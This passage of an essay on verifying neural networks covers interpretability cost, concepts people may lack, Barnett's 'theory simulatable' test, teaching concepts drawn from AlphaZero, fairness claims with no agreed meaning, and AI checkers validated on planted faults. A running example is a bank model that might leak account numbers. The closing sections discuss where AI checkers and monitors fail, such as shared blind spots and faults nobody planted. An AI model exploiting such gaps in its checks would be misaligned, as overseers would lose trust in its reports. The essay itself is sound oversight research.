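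The starting point also matters. The commenter estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years studying an image classifier that costs about $50 to train. At $250,000 per person-year, understanding it had cost 50,000 times as much as training it. He thought including the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio tenfold, and Filan expected later work to be cheaper because researchers had learned what to look for. Neither had measured how the labour grows with network size. An experimenter could do so by having teams explain networks of several sizes to the same standard and recording their hours.

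### Concepts that people may lack

Unlimited time would not help a reader who can't grasp the concepts a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept *alien* if it affects what a model does but nobody can translate it into terms people understand. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that such concepts matter little. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it.

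The paper gives no argument that either form is true. It calls for others to define the terms precisely and then prove or refute the conjecture, which it describes as necessary for its field to succeed. The weak form would not be enough for the bank, because the officer could understand 99 per cent of what the model does and still miss the part that leaks account numbers.

One reason for optimism is that a network must find regularities in its training data to do well on new data, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite networks in which researchers have found genuine algorithms. The tiny transformers that Gross and colleagues studied are a good example, since one sentence describes most of what they do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that several recent breakthroughs convinced him that researchers are on the right track.

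But a short description may still be incomprehensible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a compressed computer file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original, and that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes Alvarado and Humphreys, who ask whether people may never know some of a network's representations because these don't correspond to familiar concepts. The networks that researchers have explained most fully are small and do simple tasks, so they are weak evidence that researchers could explain a model with billions of parameters.

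In *One way to think about ML transparency*, Matthew Barnett proposes a test of whether people understand a system. He calls an algorithm *theory simulatable* if someone who had studied it for a few hours could then carry it out from memory with a pen and blank paper, however long that took. This drops the time limit in the strict definition of simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through a model's calculation in reasonable time. That limit would exclude any program that plays a game better than people do, even if its method is simple. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard game-playing method, passes Barnett's test because a person can learn its rules, but a large neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights.

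One reader objected that a person with enough paper can simulate any algorithm in principle. Barnett replied that he meant simulation in practice, and that "practically simulatable" might be a better name. Another reader pointed out that nobody could memorise a large decision tree either, and Barnett agreed that large trees are much less interpretable. Someone could also memorise how a network was trained and then train it again by hand. Barnett answered that this shows only that people understand the training procedure, not the resulting model.

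Passing Barnett's test doesn't verify a property. Anyone can learn in an hour how to play perfect chess given unlimited time, by working backwards from every possible ending, but nobody knows whether White can always win. Similarly, an officer who could run the bank's model on paper would still have to find out whether any message makes it leak.

If the officer lacks a concept she could learn, someone can teach it to her. *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (Ayonrinde, 2025) argues that researchers concentrate on making explanations faithful and pay too little attention to the person receiving them. It proposes two ways of using a model's own representations to teach people new concepts, called "Pre-Explanation Learning" and "Mechanistic Socratic Explanation". Some evidence suggests that such teaching can work. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted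 concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, and four grandmasters chose the program's moves more often after studying examples of those concepts. Four people are too few to show how well this would work for others.

Suppose the bank's model has an internal state that becomes active when a customer seems to be testing the model's limits in a way that no English word describes. A teacher could show the officer hundreds of messages that activate the state until she can predict which new ones will. The hours she spends learning count towards her verification effort. If she predicts the state correctly for 95 per cent of messages, she has learned something real, but the remaining 5 per cent may include the unusual messages that matter most. Even if she knows the concept, engineers still have to disable the state to find out whether it prevents leaks.

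### Claims without an agreed meaning

Some properties can't be checked directly because people haven't agreed on what they mean, even if a person could read everything about the model and a computer could prove any precise claim about it. Suppose a supplier claims that its loan model treats two groups of applicants fairly. In one group, 80 of 100 applicants would repay a loan, and in the other, 50 of 100 would. A model that approves exactly those who would repay treats reliable applicants in both groups alike, but it approves 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other. Whether it is fair depends on which comparison people consider important, and more hours of checking won't settle that.

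ARC has the same difficulty with its plans for large models. It says it still needs, among other things, a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's behaviour is, because without one there is no precise statement to prove. The function could be too slow to use in practice and still serve this purpose.

Error rates also lose their meaning when people don't agree on what a claim means, because nobody can mark a verdict right or wrong. The bank can ask someone with authority, such as its board or a regulator, to choose a definition. It can verify a narrower property that everyone accepts as necessary, for example that changing only an applicant's religion never changes the decision. Or it can ask a panel for its judgment and publish how much the members disagreed. A model that satisfies the narrower property may still be unfair by some people's standards, and a majority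 of the panel may be wrong.

### An AI checker, or no certificate

People who can't examine a model themselves can have an AI system do it, after testing that system on models with planted faults. If the system caught 59 planted leaks out of 59, it would meet the bank's 5 per cent limit, as a human reader would with the same result. But this evidence is a track record, like that of Burge's genius, so it supports relying on the system for similar leaks, but not for kinds nobody thought to plant. A checker built from the same data as the model may also share its blind spots.

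If the checker reports a leak, the officer can check the report herself by trying the message that causes it. If it reports none, she has no message to try and has to rely on the checker's record. A debate with a second AI model helps only if that model finds a leak the checker missed.

If none of this brings the false acceptance rate below the bank's limit, the officer can decline to certify the claim. Declining doesn't mean the claim is false, so the bank should record it as a third verdict with its own rate. Otherwise an officer who declines every difficult case could appear to have low error rates. Suppose an officer judges 100 sound models, approves 60, rejects two and declines 38. Her false rejection rate is 2 per cent, but the bank can't use 40 of the 100 sound models.

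The bank could then change what it needs to verify. The commenter on Filan's essay thought that determining whether an arbitrary network is dangerous is too hard a problem, and that developers should train systems in ways that avoid the danger. Similarly, the bank can give the model random codes instead of account numbers, so that nobody has to certify that the network keeps the account numbers secret.
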